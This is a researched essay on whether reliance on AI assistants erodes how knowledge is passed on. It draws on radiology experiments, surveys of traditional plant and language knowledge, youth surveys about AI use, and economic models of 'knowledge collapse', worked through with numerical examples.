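Experts can also give an AI's advice too little weight and still combine it badly with what they know. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied 227 professional radiologists who read chest X-rays under four conditions: the image alone, the image with an AI's estimate of how likely each disease was, the image with the patient's clinical history, and all three together. The AI did not have the clinical history, which included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

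The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, yet seeing its estimates didn't improve their diagnoses on average. The estimates helped when the AI was very confident and did harm when it was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure and harmed those who were confident. The clinical history, which the AI didn't have, did improve diagnoses, so the radiologists had useful information to add to the AI's estimates.

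Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues explain this with two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. A simplified version of the calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a doctor's own reading gives odds of O that the patient has a disease, and the AI's estimate is L times as likely if the disease is present as if it is absent. The doctor's new odds are then

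O × L^b,

where b is the weight the doctor gives the AI. If the two sources really are independent, b should be 1. If the AI has only noticed the same shadow as the doctor, its estimate adds nothing and b should be 0.

Suppose a doctor is 80 per cent sure of a diagnosis, which is odds of 4 to 1, and the AI's finding would multiply those odds by 4 if it were independent evidence. If both judgements rest on the same shadow, the doctor should stay at 80 per cent. A doctor who treats the AI as independent but gives it only half its proper weight multiplies the odds by 2, the square root of 4. The odds rise to 8 to 1, or about 89 per cent. If the treatment is worth its side effects only when the diagnosis is at least 85 per cent certain, this doctor will treat a patient who should not have been treated. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues show that giving the AI too little weight would not by itself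 make its help harmful, since the doctor would still gain something from it, but that counting the same evidence twice can. They conclude that hospitals would usually do better to give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with the AI's help.

Most chest diseases have no definitive test, so the researchers judged accuracy by agreement with a panel of five experienced radiologists. Several alternative standards gave similar results. But any such standard counts a radiologist who correctly disagrees with the panel as wrong, and testing a farmer against the official guide would have the same problem.

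People who use an assistant can easily count the same evidence twice. Someone who reads on several websites that a tumour needs surgery, and then hears the same from an assistant that learned from those websites, may feel that two sources agree, when they are closer to one. A relative's experience is often less reliable but more likely to be independent, so it can add information that a second consensus answer doesn't.

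The radiologists' caution is also a reason not to assume that everyone defers to AI. They may have been cautious because they were professionals doing familiar work, or because the AI gave them a number without arguing for it. Jones and colleagues found that a conversation with an assistant was much more persuasive than a bare statement of which answer it favoured, so the radiologists might have deferred more to a chatbot.

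### From changed text to changed belief

The Indian participants may not have forgotten anything about Diwali. They each wrote a short essay for two dollars and let a tool finish some of the sentences. Someone who accepts a suggested phrase about warmth and happiness can still know the right way to worship Laxmi. The essay matters more if someone else learns about Diwali from it.

When a model changes what people write, their beliefs sometimes change too. Sourati and colleagues describe research in which people wrote about social media with the help of a model designed to be either positive or negative about it. The writers tended to adopt the model's view in their text, and their opinions in a later survey shifted the same way. But that model was built to push one side, while an ordinary assistant that makes a festival sound generic isn't arguing against anything the writer believes.

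There is also some evidence that people's ideas remain more alike after they stop using AI. In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) had 61 students do creative tasks every day for a week, with half allowed to use ChatGPT on days two to six. On day one, before anyone had used it, ideas within each group were about equally alike, with similarity scores of 0.35 and 0.36. On day 30, all the students had to think of uses for a sponge without ChatGPT. Those who had used it earlier were no longer clearly more creative than the others, but their ideas were more alike, scoring 0.39 against 0.33.

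The study suggests that five days of using ChatGPT can leave people's answers more alike nearly a month later, but it had about thirty people in each group and tested them on a single object at the end. De Rooij and Biskjaer pooled the few studies that tested people after they had stopped using AI and also found that the likeness carried over, though they call the evidence preliminary. None of the people in these studies had spent years asking an assistant about everything.

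### The argument that assistants homogenize thought

Sourati and colleagues make the broadest case that assistants are making people more alike. They argue that models trained mostly on the writing of well-off, English-speaking people reflect those people's language, views and ways of reasoning, and that hundreds of millions of users then absorb these habits. Those users' writing enters public discussion and the training data of later models, which strengthens the pattern.

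Sourati and colleagues accept that some uniformity is useful, since people who differ too much find it hard to work together. They also accept that older technologies such as schools, books and search engines spread uniform ideas. But a reader still has to take in a method, fit it to what they already know and apply it themselves, and they adapt it in the process. Sourati and colleagues think language models remove this step by doing the reasoning and the wording for the user. The experiments on accepting faulty advice give that claim some support.

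One example from Sourati and colleagues is close to traditional knowledge. Menominee children, who are Native American, often group animals by ecological relationships such as a shared habitat, while European-American children tend to group them by biological category. Both ways are correct, but a child who learned about animals mainly from an assistant might encounter biological categories far more often. The difference between the two groups predates assistants, though, and the researchers offer no evidence that assistants have reduced it.

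Much of their other evidence concerns what models write rather than what people think. In one study they cite, researchers gave GPT-3.5 a survey of values 1,000 times, and its answers varied far less than those of people from different cultures. In another, after models polished Reddit posts, news articles and personal essays, it was harder to tell an author's age, gender or politics from the text. Users could pick up these patterns, but whether they do depends on how they use the model, as Dong and Yakura's metaphor study and Ashkinaze and colleagues' tyre study showed.

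The article is also an opinion piece, as Grimmett makes clear in *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, a notice from the researchers' university. It warns about effects on billions of people over many years, but most of the user studies it draws on are short. Sourati and colleagues acknowledge this in their open questions, citing a lack of long-term studies that follow people's memory and reasoning and check whether any changes are reversible.

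## Are families and communities still passing knowledge on?

Most of the experiments on AI advice tested people for an hour or a few weeks, but families pass knowledge on over decades. In many places, families were already passing on less before chatbots appeared, and a few studies measured the decline.

### How fast plant knowledge was disappearing

The Tsimane' of the Bolivian Amazon hunt, forage and grow crops, and most still depend on the forest for food and medicine. *Evidence of traditional knowledge loss among a contemporary indigenous society* (2013), by Victoria Reyes-García and colleagues, compares the uses of wild plants that 1,151 Tsimane' reported in 2000 and 2009. Women reported 9 per cent fewer uses in 2009, and people living close to towns reported 26 per cent fewer. At those rates, the number of uses reported would halve in about 66 years among women and in about 21 years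 near the towns.

Few studies measure the same population twice like this. Most compare old and young people at one point in time, which can mislead because the young may not have learned everything yet. *‘Some Gave It to Cow, Others to Woman’*, a study of Hungarian communities in the Romanian Carpathians, found that older people knew much more about wild orchids than younger ones did. But it cautions against attributing this to age alone, since the two groups also differed in schooling, jobs, migration and how much they worked with livestock and hay meadows. Nobody had previously surveyed foraging knowledge on the Mediterranean islands of Gozo and Kasos, so *Searching for a ghost?!* had to infer its decline partly from what old people said about their lives.

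*Wild edible plants traditionally collected and used in southern Yemen* describes two surveys about 25 years apart. In the first, which ended in 1992, even children and young people knew about as much about edible wild plants as their elders. By 2016, people over 60 had kept their knowledge, especially women in isolated villages that war and new building had not reached, but many young people could no longer remember some plants' local names or confused one plant with another. This gap between generations was new, so it reflects young people not learning what their elders knew, rather than just the normal difference between a 20-year-old and a 70-year-old.

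*Global trends of local ecological knowledge and future implications* (Aswani et al., 2018), a review of studies from many countries, found that 77 per cent of the papers reported a loss of knowledge and 15 per cent reported that it had persisted. The share of communities losing knowledge may be lower, because researchers may choose to study places where they already suspect a loss, and a paper reporting one is probably easier to publish. Knowledge of medicinal and other useful plants appeared to suffer most, but Aswani and colleagues treat this finding with caution, partly because studies of these plants made up the largest part of their sample.

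These measurements also depend on the order in which parts of the knowledge disappear. *Nine Centuries, Seven Words* reports that in southern Italian villages where some old people still use plant names from a minority dialect, people first stopped gathering the plants, then lost the detailed know-how, and kept the names longest. A researcher who tested only names there would find that much had survived, even though most of what Polanyi meant by tacit knowledge had already gone.

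### Languages that carry the only copy

Papua New Guinea has more languages than any other country. *Language and ethnobiological skills decline precipitously in Papua New Guinea* (2021) surveyed 6,190 students, who between them had 392 indigenous languages. Only 58 per cent of the students were fluent in an indigenous language, compared with 91 per cent of their parents, and the study projected that the figure would fall to 26 per cent in the next generation. The students' skill in an indigenous language closely predicted how many birds and plant uses they knew. Most local plant and animal names have no established translation into English or Tok Pisin, the national lingua franca, so a child who speaks only those two languages may have no word for a plant that a grandparent can name.

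Students who spoke indigenous languages knew varied medicinal plants, while those who spoke English or Tok Pisin knew a few, mostly species introduced from abroad. People now fear this kind of sameness from AI assistants, but here it arose without them. The survey covered only students, so it may overstate the loss of knowledge in the country as a whole.

Rodrigo Cámara-Leret and Jordi Bascompte studied how much medicinal knowledge would be lost if languages died out in *Language extinction triggers the loss of unique medicinal knowledge* (2021), the research on 12,495 plant uses that Dennison cited. They found that 73 per cent of the uses in North America, 84 per cent in New Guinea and 91 per cent in northwest Amazonia appeared in only one language. Threatened languages held over 86 per cent of this single-language knowledge in North America and northwest Amazonia. *The forest of knowledge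 under global change*, a later study of Amazonian plants, drew on 76,390 reports from the literature, 57 per cent of them from 156 Indigenous languages, more than half of which are under threat.

Both sets of figures depend on what researchers recorded. A use recorded in one language may also be well known to speakers of another whom nobody asked. The Amazonian researchers also assumed, as a worst case, that knowledge disappears with its language, although they accept that it sometimes survives. Both problems can make the figures overstate the loss, but the figures can also understate it, because knowledge can disappear while a language stays healthy.

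### Why the young stop learning

Studies repeatedly cite schooling, paid work and the shift to a more widely spoken language as causes of knowledge loss. *Cultural change and loss of ethnoecological knowledge among the Isthmus Zapotecs*, a study of an Indigenous people in southern Mexico, identifies schooling, occupation and loss of the local language as the main signs of the cultural change behind this loss. The Papua New Guinea study also cites towns, modern health care, new technologies and mass media.

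A Protestant mission reached the Tsimane' in the 1950s and brought schools and basic medical services, according to *Gendered medicinal plant knowledge contributions to adaptive capacity and health sovereignty*. Tsimane' families now sell thatch palm, rice and plantain in the towns or to visiting traders, and some of the men work for loggers and ranchers. A boy who spends his mornings in school and his afternoons on a ranch has less time to learn about plants by walking in the forest with someone who knows them.

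Letting some of this knowledge go is a reasonable choice. Reyes-García and colleagues suggest that the Tsimane' may be abandoning plant knowledge because they think it prepares them badly for the conditions they now face. Schooling and economic development have also made people materially better off, according to the Zapotec study. A family may lose a remedy but gain a clinic, and few would want to reverse that. But the benefits of schooling go to the child, while the loss of a plant use known in only one language affects everyone who might have needed it, including people not yet born. Families don't have to consider that wider loss when deciding how a child should spend the day.

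The loss of local knowledge isn't inevitable. Aswani and colleagues found that knowledge persisted where people deliberately kept up traditional practices, or where economic development gave them a reason to combine old and new knowledge. In Papua New Guinea, 88 per cent of the students wanted to teach an indigenous language to their children, but they also value the roads, schools and wages that work against this.

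### Satellite navigation in Igloolik

Inuit hunters around Igloolik, in the Canadian Arctic, began getting answers from GPS receivers well before AI assistants existed. Aporta and Higgs (2005) studied the change in *Satellite Culture*. Until then, hunters had found their way by reading their surroundings, including wind and snowdrift patterns, the stars and the movements of animals, according to a student's summary, McGill University's *Satellite Culture (Indigenous GIS)*. Many of the people who knew most were in their seventies or eighties and belonged to the last generation born on the land, according to Popular Science's *GPS gives directions, but what does it take away?*. They had memorised hundreds of place names.

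A receiver let hunters travel with little attention to any of this. Aporta and Higgs wrote that its answer to the question of where to go "required no involvement of the traveler with the environment". They explained why this matters using the philosopher Albert Borgmann's idea of the device paradigm, which he illustrated with heating. A family with a wood stove has to cut the wood, carry it in and tend the fire, and in doing so learns skills and shares out work. Central heating supplies the same warmth without any of that. Similarly, a receiver gives the direction home without the years people used to spend travelling with an older hunter and learning to find it.

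The obvious objection is that Inuit hunters had already adopted rifles and snowmobiles and remained Inuit hunters. Another student, writing in McGill University's *Aporta (2005) GIS, Wayfinding, and the Device Paradigm*, expected the two researchers to overlook this and was glad that they began with a history of the technologies Inuit had adopted. The student also listed safety, efficiency and simplicity as advantages of GPS. The safety argument is strong, since a receiver clearly helps a hunter who loses sight of landmarks in fog, and Aporta (2005) notes that communities that are mostly Inuit have numerous search and rescue operations every year.

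But an ordinary receiver shows only where the hunter is and which way the camp lies, not whether the ice in between will hold a snowmobile. A hunter who grew up reading the ice and then bought a receiver has both kinds of information and is best off, like the farmer who blends the family's planting date with the guide's. A hunter who learned to travel with the receiver may not know how to read the ice. That hunter will be in danger when the battery dies, and the hunter's children will have nobody at home to learn the skill from.

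Igloolik kept some of its trail knowledge. Aporta worked on a way to record trails on layered maps, with photographs, simulated horizons and recordings of people describing the routes, and the town's high school piloted a CD-ROM made this way. A student could learn place names from it and perhaps recognise a horizon, though Polanyi would have expected much of the skill to be missing (see the discussion of recording elders' knowledge).

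GPS is only a partial precedent for assistants. It gives everyone the correct position, but an assistant's consensus answer may be wrong for a particular valley, so relying on an assistant can do more harm. GPS also replaced one skill, navigation, while the same assistant can answer questions about illness, roofing, cooking and childcare. However, users can tell an assistant about local conditions, such as what the snow looks like, which hunters couldn't do with a GPS receiver.

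### Whom young people ask

In October 2026 the Italian association Social Warning released a survey that seemed to show children turning to AI almost as often as to their parents. Perna (2026), in *Per i ragazzi l’A.I. vale quanto mamma e papà* ("For kids, AI is worth as much as mum and dad"), reports that of about 20,000 students aged 11 to 18, 58.6 per cent took their doubts to their parents, 57 per cent to AI and only 9 per cent to teachers. The association had published the results of an earlier round a year before, in its *Osservatorio Scientifico sull’Educazione Digitale* (2026).

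| Where students look for answers | October 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Internet | 91% | 90.1% |
| Parents | 60% | 58.6% |
| Friends | 52% | 50.3% |
| AI | 46% | 57% |
| Teachers | 6% | 9% |

The share of students who chose AI rose 11 points in a year, while the share who chose parents fell by less than two. Students could choose several answers. The 2026 figures for parents and AI add up to 115.6 per cent, so at least 15.6 per cent of students must have chosen both. Most of AI's gain therefore did not come from students who stopped asking their parents altogether.

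Students may nonetheless be asking their parents less often. A girl who used to take ten questions a week to her mother and now takes two would tick "parents" both times. The survey doesn't measure this change, which would matter most for family knowledge because a child picks up recipes and remedies over thousands of small questions. O'Sullivan (2026), in *For kids, AI is as good as mom and dad*, also points out that the students described their own behaviour and that the association collected the answers at its own meetings. Those meetings are about the risks and potential of the internet, which may have affected what students reported.

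Many of the doubts were probably about schoolwork. Of the students, 70.9 per cent said they used AI to look up information and 55.5 per cent said they used it for homework. A parent who struggles to help with algebra isn't passing on much family knowledge. But 33.2 per cent said they asked AI for personal advice, which is closer to what people once asked relatives about.

Young people in other countries do this too. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that, in a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 68 per cent had asked AI for advice and 82 per cent had used it to look up information. The advice figure includes anyone who had asked even once, however. In the United States, Canada and Britain, only about 20 per cent used AI every day, and nearly half had used it a few times at most in the past month.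 Daily use was almost 40 per cent in Brazil and around 35 per cent in Japan and Italy, so researchers looking for an effect on families would do better to start there than in Britain.

Adults consult assistants on personal matters as well. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* found that 27 per cent of American adults who use the internet had significant emotional or social exchanges with AI. A mother who asks an assistant about her baby's fever instead of asking her own mother will have less to pass on when she becomes a grandmother.

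### Does AI replace the family or add to it?

Several findings suggest that AI supplements family advice. In a Google survey of more than 6,000 British teenagers, two thirds used AI at least a couple of times a week, and over 80 per cent said they would turn to their parents about problems such as cyberbullying or privacy (Rojas, 2026, *Google survey finds UK teens use AI weekly, still trust parents*). Vicki Shotbolt, who runs the organisation ParentZone, also stressed this reliance on parents in *What teenagers really think about online safety and AI* (2026), published on Google's site. Google sells an AI assistant, so it has a reason to publicise reassuring results. Parents can also act on bullying, for example by ringing the school, and an assistant usually can't. A teenager might go to a parent about bullying and still ask an assistant how long to boil an egg.

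The same survey shows knowledge passing from children to parents, since 26 per cent of the older teenagers worried that their parents couldn't recognise AI-generated or fake content.

A November 2026 study in JAMA Network Open found that young adults who used chatbots for their mental health were also more likely to talk to family and friends about some issues. We would expect the opposite if chatbots were simply replacing relatives. But people who are struggling, or who are comfortable asking for help, probably ask everyone more, and they could still be talking to their families less than they would have without a chatbot. To find out, researchers would need to follow the same people from before they started using chatbots.

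Some young people ask AI questions that they would not have asked a relative anyway. Rojas reports research by the charity Childnet in which 14 per cent of teenagers used AI to discuss things they couldn't talk about with anyone else. *Un chatbot per amico* (Vinciguerra, 2026) reports a survey for Samsung in which parents in Italy believed that 20 per cent of young people use AI for questions too difficult to put to an adult. Gregorio Ceccone, who coordinates Social Warning's research, describes a boy who preferred ChatGPT to an adult because it doesn't judge you for getting the question wrong. When a child would otherwise have kept quiet, asking an assistant doesn't replace a conversation with the family, but the family still misses a chance to find out that the child was worried.

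There is some evidence of replacement, though it is thinner. O'Sullivan cites an American survey by Common Sense Media, which studies children's use of media, in which a third of those interviewed had talked to an AI instead of a person about something serious. In the same survey, 80 per cent of AI companion users spent more time with their friends than with the AI. Gallup's researchers wrote that the patterns they found do not establish whether AI companions supplement or replace human relationships.

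These surveys all deal with feelings, homework or online safety, and none covers the knowledge at stake in the Tsimane' study. No survey seems to track whether people are turning from relatives to assistants for recipes or advice on child-rearing and farming. More than 8 million farmers use the chatbot Dennison wrote about, but that number doesn't show whom they asked before, or whether they have stopped asking. Many may have asked a government adviser or a shopkeeper who sold pesticide rather than a parent.

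### Public knowledge leaves better records

Questions are much easier to count when people ask them in public. Stack Overflow is a public website where programmers ask each other questions. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs measured its activity after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. They compared it with similar sites in Russian and Chinese, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, because ChatGPT was then bad at mathematics. Within six months, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25 per cent relative to those sites. For example, if the comparison sites had gone from 100 posts to 90 for reasons unrelated to AI, Stack Overflow would have gone from 100 to 67.5.

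Experienced users cut back on posting about as much as newer ones, and other users rated the remaining posts no better or worse than before. So people had stopped posting some valuable material, as well as simple questions the site had already answered. Posting fell most for the most widely used programming languages, which are also the ones that models learn best.

The comparison dates from 2023 and would not work today, because ChatGPT is no longer bad at mathematics. The number of new questions continued to fall. Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, noted in May 2025 that it was back to about where it had been when the site was new. He traced the start of the fall to about 2014, long before ChatGPT, so here too assistants sped up a decline that had already begun.

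In *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (2024), Gordon Burtch, Dokyun Lee and Zhichen Chen found a similar drop on Stack Overflow but none in the programming groups on Reddit, a site with more general conversation. They think the social ties between Reddit's members prevented a drop there. The people who left Stack Overflow were mostly newer users with fewer ties to the site. This differs from the earlier result.

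If that explanation is right, it is mildly encouraging for families. Stack Overflow was built for getting answers and little else, so a better source of answers could draw its users away. People call their mothers for a recipe partly to talk to them, and they might keep calling when they no longer need the recipe. But they might then talk about something else, and knowledge that relatives pass on only when answering practical questions would be lost even if the family stayed close.

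Wikipedia has held up better. In *Exploring the impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia engagement* (2024), Neal Reeves, Wenjie Yin and Elena Simperl compared twelve language editions before and after ChatGPT's release. They found no fall in readers, visits, edits or editors, though readership grew less in languages where ChatGPT was available. But in October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, reported that human page views were down by about 8 per cent on the same months of the previous year. It had just improved its detection of bots that pass for people, and it blamed the drop partly on search engines that answer questions directly, often with Wikipedia's own material. New editors come from among readers, so the foundation worries that fewer visitors will mean fewer volunteers to write and correct articles, though the drop in page views doesn't prove that editing has fallen.

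### No one has measured the effect on the next generation

No long-term study has measured how AI assistants affect the passing of knowledge from one generation to the next. Surveys of plant knowledge mostly predate assistants, and surveys of young people's AI use don't test what those people know. The experiments in which people gave up right answers, or wrote about Diwali more blandly, involved neither parents nor children.

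Such a study would be unlikely to show much yet. Suppose a community was already losing 1 per cent of its knowledge every year, the low end of what Reyes-García and colleagues found, and assistants doubled this to 2 per cent. After four years, roughly the time since ChatGPT appeared, the community would have lost 7.8 per cent of its knowledge, compared with 3.9 per cent without assistants. Differences in who turned up to be tested could easily hide a gap of four points. After 25 years the losses would be 40 per cent and 22 per cent, an obvious gap, but by then many of the people who held the lost knowledge would be dead.

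The effect of AI assistants on how knowledge is passed on is also hard to isolate because phones, roads, schools and paid work tend to reach a village at about the same time. Researchers would need to compare similar communities that took up assistants at different times, and to have tested people's knowledge in both before either began. They can still collect this baseline in places where few people use AI, but there are fewer such places each year.

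## Could widespread use of assistants make knowledge collapse?

No one has yet observed how assistants affect knowledge over several generations, so the argument that they could make it collapse rests on mathematical models, simulations and experiments with small language models. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) defines the collapse as a progressive narrowing of the information available to people and of what they think is available and worth having. By this definition, knowledge can collapse even if every book survives, because people may stop thinking the books are worth reading.

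### Cheap samples from the middle

Peterson represents a subject as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round of the simulation, 25 people choose whether to learn the traditional way (for example, by reading a whole book), to pay less for an AI's version, or to learn nothing. Traditional learning gives them a point from anywhere on the curve. The AI's points come only from the middle, and in the default setting they miss more than 40% of the curve. The community's picture of the subject is a smooth curve fitted to the 100 most recent points.

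A person's reward is larger the further their point moves this picture towards the truth. When most people rely on the AI, rare knowledge becomes scarcer and is rewarded more, which could draw people back to traditional learning. But they can judge the rewards only from earlier rounds, so they may notice the increase too late.

Peterson measured how far the community's picture was from the truth on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap). After nine generations the distance was 0.09 when the AI had no price advantage, 0.22 when it was 20 per cent cheaper and 0.40 when it was half price. Peterson describes the last result as 3.2 times further from the truth, but 0.40 is more than four times 0.09.

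These results depend on generations turning over. Every ten rounds, a new generation takes the current picture for the whole truth, and from then on even traditional learners draw only from a curve of that width. When Peterson left out the turnover, the AI still thinned the tails, but the damage didn't grow over time. The results changed little whether a generation lasted three rounds or 20.

The progressive collapse comes from young people mistaking what they have seen for all there is. Something similar may happen in families when grandchildren don't know that a plant had a use they could ask about. Peterson also suggests that each "generation" could be read as a step in a chain of AI systems, such as when one AI summarizes an article that another AI wrote.

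The collapse was much milder when people learned quickly which kind of knowledge was more valuable, or when the AI was only slightly cheaper. It was minimal when the AI covered everything within two standard deviations of the mean.

Peterson's test of four models from early 2024 suggests that a real assistant's range varies with the question. He asked the models what human well-being depends on, according to philosophers. On a scale where 1 means that a model mentioned every thinker and tradition equally often, the plain question scored 0.55. Asking for "diverse" philosophers made no clear difference, but naming a region, such as China or the Islamic world, raised the score to 0.86. Newer models also tend to make more varied claims than older ones. The simulated AI is therefore probably too narrow, at least for users who know what to ask for, though someone who has never heard of Yoruba philosophy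 is unlikely to name it.

### When learning stops paying

Even an assistant that gave varied, well-tailored advice could erode knowledge if people stopped learning for themselves. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents an economic model of this with two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge, such as how a crop disease spreads, is useful to a whole community. Context-specific knowledge, such as the state of one field this week, concerns one person's situation. The two are complements, meaning that each is worth more when combined with the other. In the model, context-specific knowledge has no value by itself, like a patient's symptoms observed by a doctor who doesn't understand the disease.

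Learning produces context-specific and general knowledge at once. A farmer who works out why one field is failing saves that field and also learns a little about the disease. Everyone who hears what the farmer learned about the disease benefits, but the farmer's own reward comes almost entirely from saving the field. The AI in the model supplies only context-specific knowledge, so it removes the farmer's reason to learn without replacing what the farmer would have added to general knowledge.

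The stock of general knowledge changes over time according to

1/X(t+1) = 1/(X(t) + λ_G·I·e) + Σ².

X(t) is the precision of the community's general knowledge in period t, which is one divided by the variance of its error. Each person puts effort e into learning, and each unit of effort adds λ_G to general knowledge. I is the size of the group that pools its knowledge. Σ² measures how much the world changes between periods, for example as new diseases appear, making old knowledge less accurate.

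Suppose Σ² is 1. The precision X can then never exceed 1, because even perfect knowledge today would leave an error variance of 1 tomorrow. If X is 0.5 and the group's learning adds another 0.5, the bracket equals 1, so 1/X is 2 in the next period and X is 0.5 again. This is a steady state, in which learning exactly makes up for change. If everyone stopped learning, 1/X would rise by 1 every period, and X would fall to a third, a quarter, a fifth and on towards zero.

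General knowledge can also have a steady state at zero, which Acemoglu and colleagues call knowledge collapse. Without general knowledge, context-specific knowledge is worthless, so nobody has a reason to learn and general knowledge stays at zero. The AI can still give excellent advice about each person's situation, but nobody can use it.

### How good advice weakens the incentive

In the model, a judgement succeeds if it falls within one unit of the truth. If τ is the precision of a person's context-specific knowledge, the chance of success is 2Φ(√τ) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The extra chance of success from a little more precision is

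g(τ) = φ(√τ)/√τ,

where φ is the height of the normal curve.

Suppose someone who learns nothing has a precision of 1, and therefore a 68 per cent chance of judging their situation well. An AI that raises the precision to 4 raises that chance to 95 per cent. But g falls from 0.242 to 0.027, so the first unit of the person's own learning now brings about a ninth of the return. Learning less is sensible for someone who is already right 95 per cent of the time, but others lose what that person would have added to general knowledge.

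Whether this leads to collapse depends on how sharply people cut their effort. In the model, effort e costs e^α/α, and people learn until the marginal cost, e^(α−1), equals the marginal return. Effort therefore responds more strongly to incentives when α is smaller.

We can find the critical value of α by looking at what happens when general knowledge is scarce. The learning needed to maintain a small stock X is proportional to X², so halving the stock cuts the required effort to a quarter. The return to learning is proportional to √X, which makes the effort people choose proportional to X^(1/(2(α−1))). If α is 1.5, halving the stock halves people's effort, which is more than the quarter required, so the stock recovers. If α is 1.2, their effort falls to about 18 per cent, which is less than required, and the stock keeps shrinking. The critical value is α = 1.25, where halving the stock cuts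 people's effort to exactly a quarter.

Above that line, a community's knowledge recovers from any starting level greater than zero, though a more accurate AI lowers the level at which it settles. Below the line, knowledge can collapse to zero and stay there. The community may still keep a high level of knowledge if it starts above a tipping point, but a more accurate AI raises that point. Once the AI is accurate enough, a high level can no longer be sustained, and knowledge declines towards zero from any starting level.

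### Which assumptions have support

In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, the trap exists only if a 10 per cent fall in the return to learning cuts effort by more than about 34 per cent (1 − 0.9⁴). Nobody has shown that people respond that strongly. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, call this response the model's pivotal unknown because Acemoglu and colleagues did not estimate it.

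There is evidence that people contribute less in public, such as the fall in questions on Stack Overflow. Kallel and El Louadi reply that the same reasoning may have moved to private chats and company wikis. They also cite studies in which customer-support agents and professional writers worked faster with AI. If people spent the saved time on harder problems, and that work added to general knowledge, the mechanism behind knowledge collapse would fail. None of this evidence measures how much people change their effort when the return on it changes.

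The assumption that advice about one's own situation is worthless without general knowledge seems too strong, since a hunter with a GPS receiver can get home without knowing the stars. If such advice has any value by itself, so does learning about one's own situation, and people would do a little of that learning even if they had no general knowledge. This would also produce some general knowledge, so a stock of zero would no longer be a steady state. A very accurate AI could still push the stock close to zero.

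The basic model also assumes that AI can't add to general knowledge. That is already untrue in fields such as mathematics, where a program can check whether a proof is correct. Acemoglu and colleagues show that a constant inflow of discoveries by AI removes the steady state in which general knowledge is zero. The assumption is more reasonable for a village's unwritten knowledge, which an AI has no way to learn or check.

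The model is probably also too optimistic because it assumes that people know exactly how accurate the AI is. In the model, they therefore reduce their effort only as far as its advice helps. But Jones and colleagues found that people who get no feedback may keep following an assistant that is often wrong. People might similarly stop learning about their own fields because of advice that doesn't suit those fields, and so lose general knowledge without making better decisions.

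### Should regulators blur the advice?

Acemoglu and colleagues show that as AI becomes more accurate, society's welfare rises up to a point and then falls. They therefore consider a rule they call garbling, which adds random noise to the AI's advice about individual situations. If general knowledge has fallen too far, regulators would suppress this advice completely until people had rebuilt that knowledge, then permit advice up to a fixed level of accuracy.

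In the example above, suppose the regulator blurred the advice so that a person's precision rose to 2 instead of 4. The return on the first unit of learning would be 0.104, nearly four times as high as with the accurate AI. But someone who still learned nothing would judge well 84 per cent of the time instead of 95. If the advice concerned a child's fever or a family's only field, those extra mistakes would be very hard to defend, especially since the benefits depend on how much more people would learn in response, which nobody has measured. Kallel and El Louadi consider the remedy politically infeasible.

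In the model, better pooling of what people learn always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely. It also raises the level of AI accuracy at which collapse becomes inevitable, but in very large groups that level grows only with the logarithm of the group's size. The Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from the MIT centre that published the model, notes that knowledge is safer where learning is "sticky", as in professions with mandatory training. Families have no equivalent requirement to learn recipes or planting dates.

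### Elders who teach anyway

Hollis Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects to modelling everyone as learning only for private gain. Real communities include people whose main concern is passing on what they know. Robbins cites research by the anthropologist Kristen Hawkes and colleagues, who found that about a third of adult women in every human population studied are past childbearing age and still productive. Their reward comes through their dependants and apprentices, so an AI that gives young people good advice doesn't remove the elders' reason to teach.

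Mathematically, the elders add a constant inflow to the stock of general knowledge. Suppose Σ² is 1, the elders add 0.25 in every period and nobody else learns anything. The law of motion becomes

1/X(t+1) = 1/(X(t) + 0.25) + 1.

In a steady state, X² + 0.25X − 0.25 = 0, so X ≈ 0.39, compared with a maximum of 1. Zero is no longer a steady state, because a community that started with nothing would immediately learn something from its elders. Robbins points out that Acemoglu and colleagues made the same change when they added discoveries by AI. When X is 0.39, the chance of getting a general judgement right is 47 per cent, compared with 68 per cent at the maximum.

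The objection's mathematics is correct, but the 0.25 has to be what young people take in, and elders control only what they offer. In southern Yemen, people over 60 still knew the wild plants well when many of the young confused one with another. If the young took in only a tenth as much, the inflow would be 0.025 and the stock would settle at about 0.15. This decline is gentler than one might expect because, in the model, knowledge fades more slowly when little is left. Some real knowledge disappears more abruptly, as the method for making the limestone brick did when its last maker died.

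The supply of knowledgeable elders isn't constant either. Today's elders learned what they know when they were young, so a generation that relies on assistants will become less knowledgeable grandparents. Robbins's floor could therefore last for decades and then give way.

*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) models people who can either find out a fact themselves, at a cost c, or ask an AI at almost no cost. The AI learns from what people write, including what they copied from it, and facts can change between versions of the AI. People switch to whichever option leaves them better off, until the AI is right with probability 1 − c. If c is 0.3, the AI is right 70 per cent of the time and people are no better off than before it existed. Anthropologists call this result Rogers' paradox, after an earlier model of people who copy one another.

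If u is 0.05 and every text has a human writer, about 12 per cent of people must keep finding things out to sustain this balance. If 5 per cent of people are elders who always do so, others can leave more of the work to them. Only another 7 per cent then find things out, and the AI is still right 70 per cent of the time. Elders raise the AI's accuracy only if they make up more than 12 per cent of the population. At 20 per cent, the AI would be right about 79 per cent of the time.

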